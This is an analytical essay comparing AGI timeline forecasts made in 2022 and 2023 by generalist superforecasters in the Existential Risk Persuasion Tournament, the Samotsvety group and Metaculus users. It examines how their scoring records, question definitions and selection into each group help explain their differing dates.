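# AGI timeline forecasts by skilled forecasters who follow AI closely

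## The forecasters, their scores and two explanations for their earlier dates

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive, usually given as a median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. Company leaders and AI researchers publish timelines. So do forecasters whose reputations rest on the many forecasts they have made on other subjects, which forecasting platforms have scored.

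In 2022 and 2023, forecasters with strong records disagreed by decades about when AGI would arrive. Superforecasters, who had earned that title mostly on questions about world politics, gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters who had spent far more time on AI, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030 under the same definition. Both figures appear in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Benjamin Todd's review of expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to do the most good and treats AI risk as a leading priority. The superforecasters may have known too little about the technology, or groups like Samotsvety may have attracted people who already expected AGI soon.

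### Who the forecasters are

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with thousands of online volunteers. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the project won by picking out the top 2% of its volunteers each year, naming them superforecasters and putting them on teams together for the following year. The questions mostly concerned geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than luck would produce. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*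 (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) likewise reports that their accuracy held up for two years running across hundreds of questions and many topics.

Good Judgment Inc, the company that came out of the project, still awards the superforecaster title and recruits from its public site, Good Judgment Open (GJ Open). The title has never required knowledge of machine learning. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The 2048 figure comes from the 33 superforecasters who answered the tournament's AGI question.

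Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland began Samotsvety as a team on Foretell, a forecasting site about technology and security policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET folded Foretell into INFER, a larger government-facing program, in January 2022. RAND (2024) relaunched INFER as the RAND Forecasting Initiative and has since closed it, leaving a read-only archive. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), anyone interested could apply, and applicants needed no background in the subjects. The three founders did very well on Foretell and then invited others to join the team. By Samotsvety's account, the newcomers had "very strong track records of accuracy and sensible comments", mostly on GJ Open, though some strong forecasters joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards EA.

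In 2022 Lifland reported that about five members of the group had some AI expertise. Most members had at least read Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report on whether advanced AI might take power from people, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. That is much more attention than a typical tournament question gets, but it is well short of a working knowledge of machine learning, and the main text they studied was about the dangers of AI rather than when AGI would arrive.

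Many people are both superforecasters and members of Samotsvety. Of the sixteen members profiled in Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, eight hold the superforecaster title. In the AGI debate, the two groups therefore differ mostly in how closely they follow AI and how their members joined, and less in forecasting skill. The XPT participants are better described as *generalist* superforecasters, meaning people with top Good Judgment records who were not chosen for their knowledge of AI.

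Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two more groups of forecasters that writers often confuse, its users as a whole and its top-ranked users. Anyone can open an account and answer a question. When people cite "Metaculus" on AGI, they usually mean the community prediction, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as a time-weighted median of everyone who has forecast on the question. Nearly 2,000 people have answered the main AGI question. Lifland gave this crowd little weight in 2022 because he guessed that fewer than a fifth of the users forecasting on AI had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. The top-ranked users are a far smaller group with long scored records. They also overlap with the other groups, since Lifland ranked tenth on the site's leaderboard, according to a commenter under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*.

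### How the scores work

The most common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

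Some sites use an older version that adds up the error for every answer option. In GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), the same 70% forecast scores 0.09 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no", for a total of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2. Anyone comparing scores from different sites has to check which version each site uses.

Raw scores also depend heavily on how hard the questions were. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculate that a forecaster who knows an event's true probability q and states it has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), using the 0-to-1 version. For a 30% event that is 0.21. If a forecaster's average so far is 0.09, answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90% will worsen that average in expectation, even if they know the probability exactly. Someone who answers only near-certain questions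 can therefore have a better Brier score than someone who understands more.

The usual remedy is to compare each forecaster with other people on the same question. GJ Open takes a user's average daily Brier score, subtracts the crowd's median daily score, and multiplies the difference by the share of days on which the user had a forecast standing. If the user scores 0.18 and the median is 0.32, the difference is −0.14, which is better than the median because lower Brier scores are better. If the user had a forecast standing on only half the days, the result is −0.07. The site ranks people on a themed set of questions by the sum of these relative scores, counting a skipped question as 0. INFER's leaderboards worked in a similar way.

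Metaculus derives two scores from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it does not. The peer score is 100 times the average difference between one user's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If a user says 80% while all others say 60%, the user gains about 29 points if the event happens and loses about 69 if it does not. Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes severely, more so than the Brier score does.

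A forecaster's rank depends on how these scores are combined nearly as much as on the scores themselves. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes one leaderboard that ranks users by the sum of their baseline scores, which rewards answering many questions. Another ranks them by average peer score, weighted by how long each forecast stood, which rewards forecasting better than other users. The top 1% on each earn gold medals. Most of the AGI forecasts at issue predate this system. Until late 2023 the main ranking used Metaculus points, which rewarded both things at once, and Sempere and Lawsen thought that a newcomer who copied the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. They found at least one user in the top ten whose forecasts were worse, question for question, than the community's. Being top-ranked on Metaculus in 2022 was therefore weaker evidence of skill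 than it sounds, and a claim about such a user's skill needs to be backed by their accuracy figures.

The Good Judgment side has weaknesses too. Sempere and Lawsen report a proof that the scoring rule on GJ Open and Foretell is not *proper*, so forecasters can sometimes improve their expected score by entering a probability they do not believe. Sempere knew the rule from experience, having co-founded a group that did very well under it.

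### The charge against the generalists

80,000 Hours objects that the XPT superforecasters "lack expertise in AI" and made predictions about the growth of training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into building a model) that have already proved wrong. They also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their timelines. Much of the argument for early AGI rests on the growth of compute, so a forecaster who underestimates that growth will probably underestimate the pace of AI as well.

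Ignorance of AI does not easily explain the whole gap, though, because people with plenty of expertise made similar mistakes. 80,000 Hours notes that published AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they moved the date to 2025, though AI could arguably already do it. Todd says that forecasting AI takes a different skill from doing AI research, since a specialist in one type of algorithm may have no particular grasp of broad trends. If he is right, the best forecasters would have both skills, which is the case for listening to Samotsvety.

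Todd writes that, compared with the superforecasters, "Samotsvety are selected for interest in AI", and his table of strengths and weaknesses describes the group as more selected to think AI is a big deal. He has a similar worry about Metaculus, whose forecasters seem to him unusually interested in AI. He also notes that all three groups proved themselves on near-term events, and that this skill may not carry over to a new technology years away. He gives some weight to everyone's forecasts.

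### Familiarity and selection

The *familiarity explanation* is that studying AI causes forecasters to give earlier dates. A person who follows machine learning sees how much performance has improved with more compute and data, learns which supposed obstacles have already been overcome, and projects the trend forward. A generalist relies on habits that worked well in geopolitical forecasting. AI Impacts reports that, of the techniques the Good Judgment Project taught, only the use of comparison classes (asking how often events of this kind have happened before) had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. This technique is excellent for forecasting a coup or an election, but AGI has no obvious comparison class, and a forecaster who chooses "radical new technologies" will tend to arrive at a late date. On this account, a generalist who learned what Samotsvety's members know would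 move most of the way to their dates.

According to the *selection explanation*, some people expect AGI soon before they study AI closely, for reasons such as temperament, an early encounter with the idea, or friends who take it seriously. These people are more likely to find AI forecasting interesting, to be invited to a group that discusses it, and to answer an AGI question on a website. The group's median is then early because of who is in it. If this explanation is right, teaching a generalist about AI would change their forecast little, and a random sample of good forecasters would give late dates however much they read about AI.

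Under both explanations, people who know more about AI would give earlier dates, so that correlation cannot separate them. Both can also be partly true. Suppose two groups have medians 20 years apart. If members of the group with the earlier median were already 12 years earlier than the typical generalist when they joined, and study moved them another 8, selection accounts for 60% of the gap and familiarity for the rest. The two processes can also reinforce each other. Someone might read about scaling, shorten their timeline and therefore join a group that discusses AI, where they then read what the other members read. Samotsvety's members, for example, spent weeks studying the Carlsmith report as part of the group.

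Neither explanation settles who is right, since an early date that came from temperament may still prove correct and a well-informed one may prove wrong. But selection could make the forecasts less independent as evidence. If eleven forecasters came together because they already agreed, their consensus deserves much less weight than the same consensus among people who reached their views separately.

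Two other differences between the groups, timing and effort, complicate the comparison. The XPT forecasts date from 2022 and Samotsvety's 28% from 2023, so some of the gap may reflect what happened in between. In the discussion under *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a superforecaster agreed that superforecasters sometimes do not try as hard as they could, and added that they have little incentive to investigate every question deeply. A forecaster with no special expertise who spends a month on a question may do better than one who spends twenty minutes, and group medians do not show whether a group lacked knowledge or time.

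### Five predictions that help to tell them apart

The two stories diverge on what should happen in particular circumstances. Five predictions follow from the familiarity explanation, and their failure would favour selection.

1. *AI-focused forecasters score better than generalists on AI questions that have been settled.* If study brings real understanding, it should show in questions about benchmarks, compute and new models that have already resolved. The trouble is that a habitual optimist also scores well when progress is fast. There is a timing problem too, which Metaculus illustrates with ten five-year questions, each of which has a 50% chance of resolving "yes" in the first week and otherwise waits the full five years to resolve "no". An optimist who says 99% to all ten looks brilliant after a week, when only the five successes have resolved, and poor after five years. Metaculus keeps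 early-resolving questions in their original scoring period for this reason. A tally of AI milestones halfway through their term flatters whoever expected them soonest.

2. *Members from outside the community give the same dates as members from inside it.* This would count against selection through EA in particular. Samotsvety made the comparison possible by publishing a separate aggregate in 2022 for the five of its eleven participating forecasters who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining. Five people is a tiny sample. They also joined by invitation, and several became more involved in EA afterwards, so agreement might reflect the group's influence on them. A person can have no connection with EA and still have joined out of a prior conviction that AI matters.

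3. *Technically trained people outside the community also give early dates.* If researchers with no tie to EA or to forecasting groups expected AGI early, exposure to the technology would look sufficient. Late dates from them would suggest that something besides knowledge produces the early ones. Yet researchers have no scored record, and their answers swing with the wording. In the survey that 80,000 Hours discusses, they put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047, but only a 20% chance on the automation of all occupations by 2079. Choosing which technical people to ask brings selection back in. The staff of AI companies are close to the technology, and many of them took the job because they expected it to succeed.

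4. *Generalists shorten their dates after studying AI.* Of the five, this comes nearest to an experiment, because it changes the supposed cause and watches the effect. A large move would favour familiarity. If generalists read the material, debated it with specialists and stayed where they were, lack of information could hardly be what kept their dates late. Much depends on the design, however. Organisers who worry about AI may choose readings that persuade more than they inform, and a participant may shift out of politeness towards the experts in the room. A failure to move has innocent explanations as well, since a few weeks of reading do not equal years of following a field.

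5. *Generalists move towards the early dates as evidence arrives.* When one side of a dispute keeps moving and the other stays put, the side that stayed put seems to have known something first. Convergence from the late side would thus support familiarity, and a retreat by the early group would support selection. But a forecaster who leaned early by temperament gets the same vindication from a run of fast progress as one who understood the causes. A generalist who waited for the evidence and then updated may have reasoned perfectly well in 2022, on what anyone could know then. And because the early forecasts are public and famous, some of the movement towards them may be imitation.

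## What each group forecast in 2022 and 2023

All five predictions compare one group's dates with another's. These comparisons are valid only if the groups were forecasting the same event, and in 2022 and 2023 they mostly were not. AGI meant an economic transformation in one forecast, success in a conversation test in another, and a short list of benchmarks in a third. Rewording a question could also change the same people's answers by decades. However, generalists and AI-focused forecasters once answered nearly the same question within a few months of each other, and their forecasts still differed widely.

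### Samotsvety in September 2022

Samotsvety first published AGI forecasts after a reader asked Lifland for the group's timelines and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, requested forecasts on three AGI questions. Eleven members answered Lifland's survey. Together they gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years, by late 2042, and a 73% chance by 2100. Individual answers ranged from 10% to 70% for the 20-year question and from 45% to 80% for 2100, and members from outside EA gave broadly similar figures. Nobody had time to write out their reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 32% was based on knowledge of AI.

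The definition came from the foundation's grantmaking team, the Future Fund. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) says AGI has arrived once AI systems bring about a transformation as profound as the one that would occur if, for any job a human can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. The AI need not replace every worker. People might still provide emotional support, and AI that automated scientific research would probably be enough. Human extinction caused by AI would count automatically. Because the definition depends on AI's effect on the world, an impressive laboratory demonstration alone would not meet it.

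Nick Beckstead published his probabilities under the same definition that month, giving AGI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. He and his co-authors already thought AI was the development most likely to alter humanity's course this century. Samotsvety was still considerably more confident than he was that AGI would come soon, so the group had not simply copied its 32% from its nearest EA funder.

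### Eight forecasts from January 2023

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, then wanted an updated forecast for a review of published timelines. Samotsvety met on 21 January 2023, and eight members submitted numbers. This time AGI meant a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to identify the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Those participants had to be in the top 5% for general and specialist knowledge, and to have access to experts. The forecasters knew that the test was imperfect and were told to interpret it "in spirit".

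On average they gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The mean year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance was 2041. The individual answers are below, with each 2030 probability also converted to odds. The published list has no F2.

| Forecaster | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Odds | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 0.64 | 2034 |
| F3 | 28% | 0.39 | 2039 |
| F4 | 26% | 0.35 | 2039 |
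| F5 | 35% | 0.54 | 2037 |
| F6 | 40% | 0.67 | 2035 |
| F7 | 33% | 0.49 | 2037 |
| F8 | 20% | 0.25 | 2050 |
| F9 | 23% | 0.30 | 2060 |

Samotsvety prefers to pool probabilities by the geometric mean of odds. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so F1's 39% becomes 0.39/0.61, or 0.64. Multiplying the eight odds gives about 0.00115, and the eighth root of that is 0.429. Odds o convert back to a probability as o/(1 + o), which gives 0.429/1.429, or 30%. The ordinary average is 30.5%, which the group rounds up to 31%.

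The two methods give similar results here because the forecasters gave similar answers, but the results diverge when forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9% because a forecast near zero pulls it down much more. In September, Lifland had guarded against extreme forecasts by removing the highest and lowest answer to each question before pooling the rest.

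The choice of summary matters more for the dates. The years by which the eight forecasters gave AGI a 50% chance are 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060, so the median is 2038. The two latest answers raise the mean to 2041. Epoch AI got a third date, 2043, by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and pooling the curves. The pooled curve also gives a 28% chance by 2030, which matches the figure 80,000 Hours attributes to the group. Samotsvety's January median could therefore be quoted as 2038, 2041 or 2043, all based on the same set of forecasts.

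The group's estimate of the year with a 90% chance of AGI is even less reliable. The published mean, 2164, leaves out two members who gave no year because they thought a catastrophe might well prevent AGI from ever arriving. Leaving them out makes the group look more confident than it was.

### What changed in four months

A straight line between Samotsvety's January forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives a probability of roughly 50% by late 2042. In September the group had forecast 32% by that date. Samotsvety describes the old numbers as "a bit lower", which understates an increase of about 18 percentage points.

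The group gave several reasons. Members had spent more time thinking, including about whether they had been hearing a skewed selection of arguments. They had used the latest AI systems, watched other people build products on them, and seen reports that Microsoft might invest billions more in OpenAI. They had also begun to think through AI progress year by year and consider what might slow it down. One risk was a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without that risk.

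This last change was partly a change of method. Some members had relied on general rules for estimating the chance of events that have never happened. Laplace's rule, the simplest of these, treats each year of AI research as a failed attempt. After n failures, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts at m/(n + m + 1). If the count starts in 1956, when the field is usually said to have begun, there had been 66 failures by 2022, and the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is 20/87, or 23%. Tom Davidson's *semi-informative priors*, a more careful variant of this rule that starts with a much lower chance of success, give 11% by 2050 in Epoch AI's review.

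Models built on evidence about AI itself tend to give earlier dates. Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, using the human brain and evolution as guides, and then projects when someone will be able to afford it. It gives a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI thinks a shift from the first kind of model towards the second explains much of Samotsvety's update. A forecaster who changes which evidence they trust in this way can move their forecast decades earlier without learning anything new about AI. Close study of the field may be a good reason to make the shift, but a person who already expects AGI soon would also find the second kind of model more appealing.

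None of the group's listed reasons concerns the change of definition, which may explain part of the 18-point change. A system could pass a conversation test years before it transformed the economy, if it were expensive to run or if firms and regulators were slow to accept it. The conversation test could also be the harder standard, since judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become economically powerful, as Samotsvety admits. A change of personnel is a less likely cause, since eight of the ten people credited with contributing to the January round had also forecast in September. The 18 points therefore combine the effects of new evidence, new methods and a new question, which can't be separated using the published numbers.

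### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The generalists' forecasts come from the XPT, which ran from June through October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included people who worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and existential risk in general, so the "all experts" figure does not represent AI experts alone.

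The tournament had 59 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then joined separate online groups for superforecasters and experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Their forecasts therefore got far more care than ordinary survey answers, but thirty hours divided evenly over 59 questions would still leave only about half an hour for each.

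The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts about 2100, so for the long-run questions it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for accurately predicting what other forecasters will say. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

Two of the questions bear directly on AGI. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports the answers as they stood on 31 October 2022. One question asked for the date of "advanced AI", meaning a single system that could do four things:

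- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve interview-level programming problems from a benchmark called APPS
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. The median for the AI domain experts alone was also 2046, but only nine of them answered, compared with between 32 and 34 superforecasters.

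The other question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. AI domain experts gave it 9%, 46% and 87%. Only five of these experts answered, so their 9% could easily have been some other small number. Using a named person as the judge avoids disputes over benchmarks but adds uncertainty about that person's judgment, and one team listed convincing Bostrom among the possible obstacles.

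Lack of exposure to the case for early AGI cannot fully explain the late dates. In their written arguments, teams discussed the scaling hypothesis (the view that bigger models and more data will lead to AGI without new breakthroughs), Cotra's model, and DeepMind's Gato, an early system trained on many different tasks. One team noted that the Metaculus median for an easier version of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. Those who expected AGI late replied that predictions about AI had been too optimistic for 75 years and that current methods might stall before producing general ability. One team pointed out that the Metaculus crowd was giving earlier dates for a harder test, and concluded that the crowd was underestimating how difficult it is for an AI to generalise.

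Some of the arguments had little to do with AI. A single system had to meet all four criteria, and one team wondered whether a laboratory with a good enough system would bother to test it on an old Atari game. Reading such arguments is no substitute for years of following the field, but the teams had seen the main ones and given them less weight than Samotsvety did.

Over the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. The spread among AI domain experts grew by 35% despite discussion, but there were only nine experts, so one or two of them changing their minds could explain the increase.

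### Metaculus, and a table that needs correcting

Hadshar gives Metaculus users' median dates for AGI on the day the XPT closed as 2028 for the "weak" version of the question and 2040 for the "strong" one. The weak question is fairly easy to settle. Under the rules in Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a confident and credible statement from the developers can be enough, and the question's author and two AI experts vote on disputed cases. The strong question is stricter. As copied in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, it says the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text, and must also have general robotic abilities.

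Hadshar ranked the XPT's advanced-AI question as harder than the weak Metaculus question and easier than the strong one. Metaculus users forecast 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one, so their date for the XPT question should have fallen between the two. The superforecasters gave 2060, 20 years later than the Metaculus date for the strong question. The difference in definitions therefore cannot explain the gap and, if anything, makes it look smaller.

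The Metaculus crowd was also close to Samotsvety. According to Epoch AI, 314 people had forecast on the strong question by 11 October 2022, and their combined forecast gave AGI a 29% chance by 2030. Three months later, Samotsvety's eight members gave 31%, on a test that didn't include robotics. People with no special record of scored forecasts evidently predicted early dates too, which makes it harder to attribute Samotsvety's early dates to its forecasting skill.

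In its summary table, 80,000 Hours gives a four-part definition for Metaculus that includes robotic manipulation, then describes the XPT and Samotsvety forecasts as using the "same definition as above". The XPT question also had four parts, but none involved a robot. Samotsvety's January definition had only one part, the Turing test, with a stronger human opponent. The XPT's 25% chance by 2048 and Samotsvety's 28% chance by 2030 are often contrasted, but they are forecasts of different events.

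The XPT and Samotsvety tests may be more similar than they look, because an AI that could compete with a very knowledgeable person who has experts to consult, in front of suspicious judges, would probably also be able to answer difficult questions and write code. Mixing either test with a definition based on human labour is far more misleading.

### The closest comparison

From November 2022 to February 2023, the institute sent XPT participants a follow-up survey, and 78 of the 80 superforecasters answered its AGI question. The survey defined AGI as "any scenario in which cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI powers a comparably profound transformation. Samotsvety had used almost word for word the same definition in September. Hadshar reports that the median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% for the superforecasters, 20% for the 23 AI domain experts who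 answered and 25% for all 59 experts. Samotsvety had given a 32% probability by late 2042.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What counted as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Samotsvety (11)** | September 2022 | Transformation equal to cheap AI replacing human labour | 32% by late 2042, 73% by 2100 |
| **XPT superforecasters (78)** | November 2022 to February 2023 | Cheap AI able to replace human labour, or an equal transformation | 13% by 2070 |
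| **XPT AI domain experts (23)** | November 2022 to February 2023 | As for the 78 superforecasters | 20% by 2070 |
| XPT superforecasters (32–34) | October 2022 | Four tests in one system | 50% by 2060 |
| XPT experts (23–24) | October 2022 | Four tests in one system | 50% by 2046 |
| Metaculus users | October 2022 | Strong question, including robotics | 50% by 2040 |
| Samotsvety (8) | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |

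The three rows in bold compare the superforecasters with Samotsvety. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, less than half the probability Samotsvety gave for 2042. Spreading Samotsvety's probability evenly between its 2042 and 2100 figures gives about 52% by 2070, four times the superforecasters' forecast.

The two definitions still differ slightly in wording. The survey counted AI that could replace all human labour even if the economy had not yet changed, which makes its definition of AGI slightly easier to meet. The Future Fund's longer text included clarifications that make its own definition easier to meet, such as the allowance for jobs that people keep. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a fourfold gap.

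Pooling could account for part of the difference. The institute reported medians, which can hide a minority with high probabilities, and about 26% of the superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 at least 50% likely. The published figures imply an ordinary average between about 16% and 45%, still below 52%. The average would be about 16% if that 26% all said exactly 50%, the next 24% said 13% and the rest said zero. It would be about 45% if the 26% were certain, the next 24% said just under 50% and the rest said 13%. The geometric mean of odds might well be lower than the ordinary average, because it responds strongly to answers near zero.

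The superforecasters gave a much lower number than Samotsvety, even though as a group they had more recent evidence. Samotsvety's September round ended well before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some superforecasters may have replied in November, but their survey stayed open for months after the release, so the timing doesn't support the usual excuse that they answered before ChatGPT.

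A reply under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compares the two groups' forecasts of AI risk, listing the larger sample and the use of incentives in the XPT's favour. In Samotsvety's favour it lists two guesses, that its members had thought about AI for longer and that they had deeper technical expertise. But the XPT's advantage in incentives does not apply to the 13%, which came from a follow-up survey that participants answered alone and without rewards. Samotsvety's September round was also a plain survey.

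The lack of incentives may have made the survey answers careless. The same 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that global economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and 3% that it would do so by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. About 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, but only 26% had given it a probability of 50% or more by 2070. The gap was wider among the experts, 61% of whom agreed while 36% had given it that probability. The 13% is best read as a rough sign that most superforecasters thought AGI by 2070 unlikely.

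During the tournament, the superforecasters also forecast the price of computing power, spending on the largest training runs and improvements in algorithms, which are all inputs to Cotra's model. With their numbers, the model gives about a 35% chance that someone could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2070. Hadshar warns against reading this as the forecasters' own view, because the result depends heavily on Cotra's other assumptions. But it does suggest that the supply of computing power was not their only doubt. Many of them seem to have thought that enough computation would not by itself produce AGI, or that AGI would not quickly transform the economy.

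Definitions also had a large effect within each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that forecasting platforms tend to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions because platforms need criteria that someone can check, and such criteria make a narrower and easier target. The superforecasters fit this pattern. They gave a 50% chance that AI would pass four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Ignoring differences in definition could even reverse the order of the groups. If its probability is spread evenly over time, Samotsvety's September forecast reaches 50% in the late 2060s, several years after the superforecasters' date for advanced AI.

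The AI domain experts worked on AI or its risks, so if familiarity with the subject produced early dates, their forecasts should have been close to Samotsvety's. Under nearly the same definition, they gave 20% by 2070, which is much closer to the generalists' 13%. This is modest evidence, because the experts were few, their answers were hasty, and some may have known more about AI policy or risk than about how the systems work. It still counts against the idea that the generalists forecast late dates mainly because they did not know the field.

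The spread of opinion among the superforecasters fits the selection explanation somewhat better. About twenty of the 78 gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, which is roughly the chance Samotsvety gave it in September. That is more people than took part in either of Samotsvety's rounds. A small team drawn from those twenty would have published much the same forecast, whether or not its members knew more about AI than the other 58.

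## What the scored track records show about long-range skill

People who trust Samotsvety's AGI dates over those of other forecasters usually do so because its members have repeatedly beaten many competitors on public forecasting platforms, which few others who publish AGI timelines have done. But nearly all of the questions they won on resolved within a year, and the generalist superforecasters earned their title on similar questions.

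### Samotsvety on INFER

Samotsvety became known through INFER, then called CSET-Foretell, where it won the team contest in each of the first two seasons. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the first season ran from February 2020 to March 2021, with 152 people ranked, and the second ran from then until the end of 2021, with 397 ranked. In the platform's season totals, a negative score is better than the crowd's.

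| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | INFER's "Pro Forecasters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | – |
| 2021, as published in September 2022 | −2.43 | −1.039 | 0.064 |
| 2021, as published later | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |

Samotsvety's current page shows a wider lead for 2021 than the group first published in September 2022, most likely because some of that season's questions were still open then. The individual rankings seem to have shifted too. The current page lists the three founders as fifth, sixth and seventh in 2020, but Lifland's entry further down lists him as first in both seasons.

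Samotsvety's home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that the team won by an "absolutely obscene margin" and was about twice as good as the next-best team. The ratio means very little, because a team with a relative score of zero has matched the crowd and may still be skilled. In 2020 the second team barely beat the crowd, so the same arithmetic would make Samotsvety nearly 15 times as good as that team.

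The advantage per question is more informative. The RAND Forecasting Initiative counts 298 scored questions over seven seasons, or about 43 a season. If 2021 was typical, Samotsvety beat the crowd by about 0.076 per question. On the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, a forecaster gains about that much by saying 77% when the crowd says 70% and the event happens. An edge that size across a whole season is hard to get by luck, but it is much less dramatic than Alexander's description. Some of the margin over other teams may reflect effort, since a team that skips a question gets a zero for it.

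Samotsvety's win over the INFER Pro Forecasters is also impressive, since Lifland puts the number of Pros at about 50 in 2021. But the two groups were not entirely separate, as at least four Samotsvety members have been INFER Pro Forecasters at some point.

Members also did well on GJ Open. Samotsvety lists scores for twelve of them, and all twelve beat the median forecaster on the questions they answered, with Brier scores between 63% and 82% of the median. Yagudin scored 0.185 against a median of 0.275, and Sempere 0.206 against 0.29. The group's fourth place on Insight Prediction, a betting site, is much weaker evidence because it came from one large bet that Russia would invade Ukraine.

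### Top Metaculus users in the same group

Some of the best-known Metaculus forecasters belong to Samotsvety, so citing both partly counts the same people twice. The clearest case is Lifland, who ranked ninth on Metaculus's overall leaderboard as of his 2022 *Personal forecasting retrospective*. He attributes that rank to trying to predict on nearly every question for about a year. His final forecasts before questions closed were about as accurate as the community's.

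That is better than it sounds, because pooling many forecasts cancels out individual errors, so most people do worse than the crowd they belong to. In the discussion under Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts, another Metaculus user argued that Lifland would have beaten the community comfortably if he had cared less about volume, and that a team of people like him should beat it by more. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the EA Forum, similarly distinguishes a prolific forecaster who is good but not great from a brilliant one who answers few questions. The brilliant forecaster is the one to consult on a hard question, though the prolific one may contribute more to a platform.

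Lifland's own AGI dates were close to Samotsvety's. In 2022 he gave transformative AI about a 20% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by around 2050. A straight line between those points gives 33% by 2042, close to the 32% that Samotsvety published in September 2022 for AGI by that year. According to the retrospective, Lifland had only recently adopted these dates. His earlier ones roughly matched those of Holden Karnofsky, a writer on transformative AI, who gave it a 50% chance by 2060. Lifland moved his dates about ten years earlier partly because AI systems had improved on a mathematics benchmark much faster than he expected.

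Juan Cambeiro belongs to three of the groups, as a superforecaster, an analyst for Metaculus and a member of Samotsvety who contributed to its September 2022 forecasts. His Brier score on GJ Open was 0.25 against a median of 0.317. He came first in a COVID-19 forecasting tournament run by IARPA and in GJ Open's challenge on the 2020 US election. Pablo Stafforini, a philosopher and active Metaculus user, won two tournaments, came third in another, and contributed to both of Samotsvety's AGI rounds. Samotsvety published both men's forecasts only among its anonymous results.

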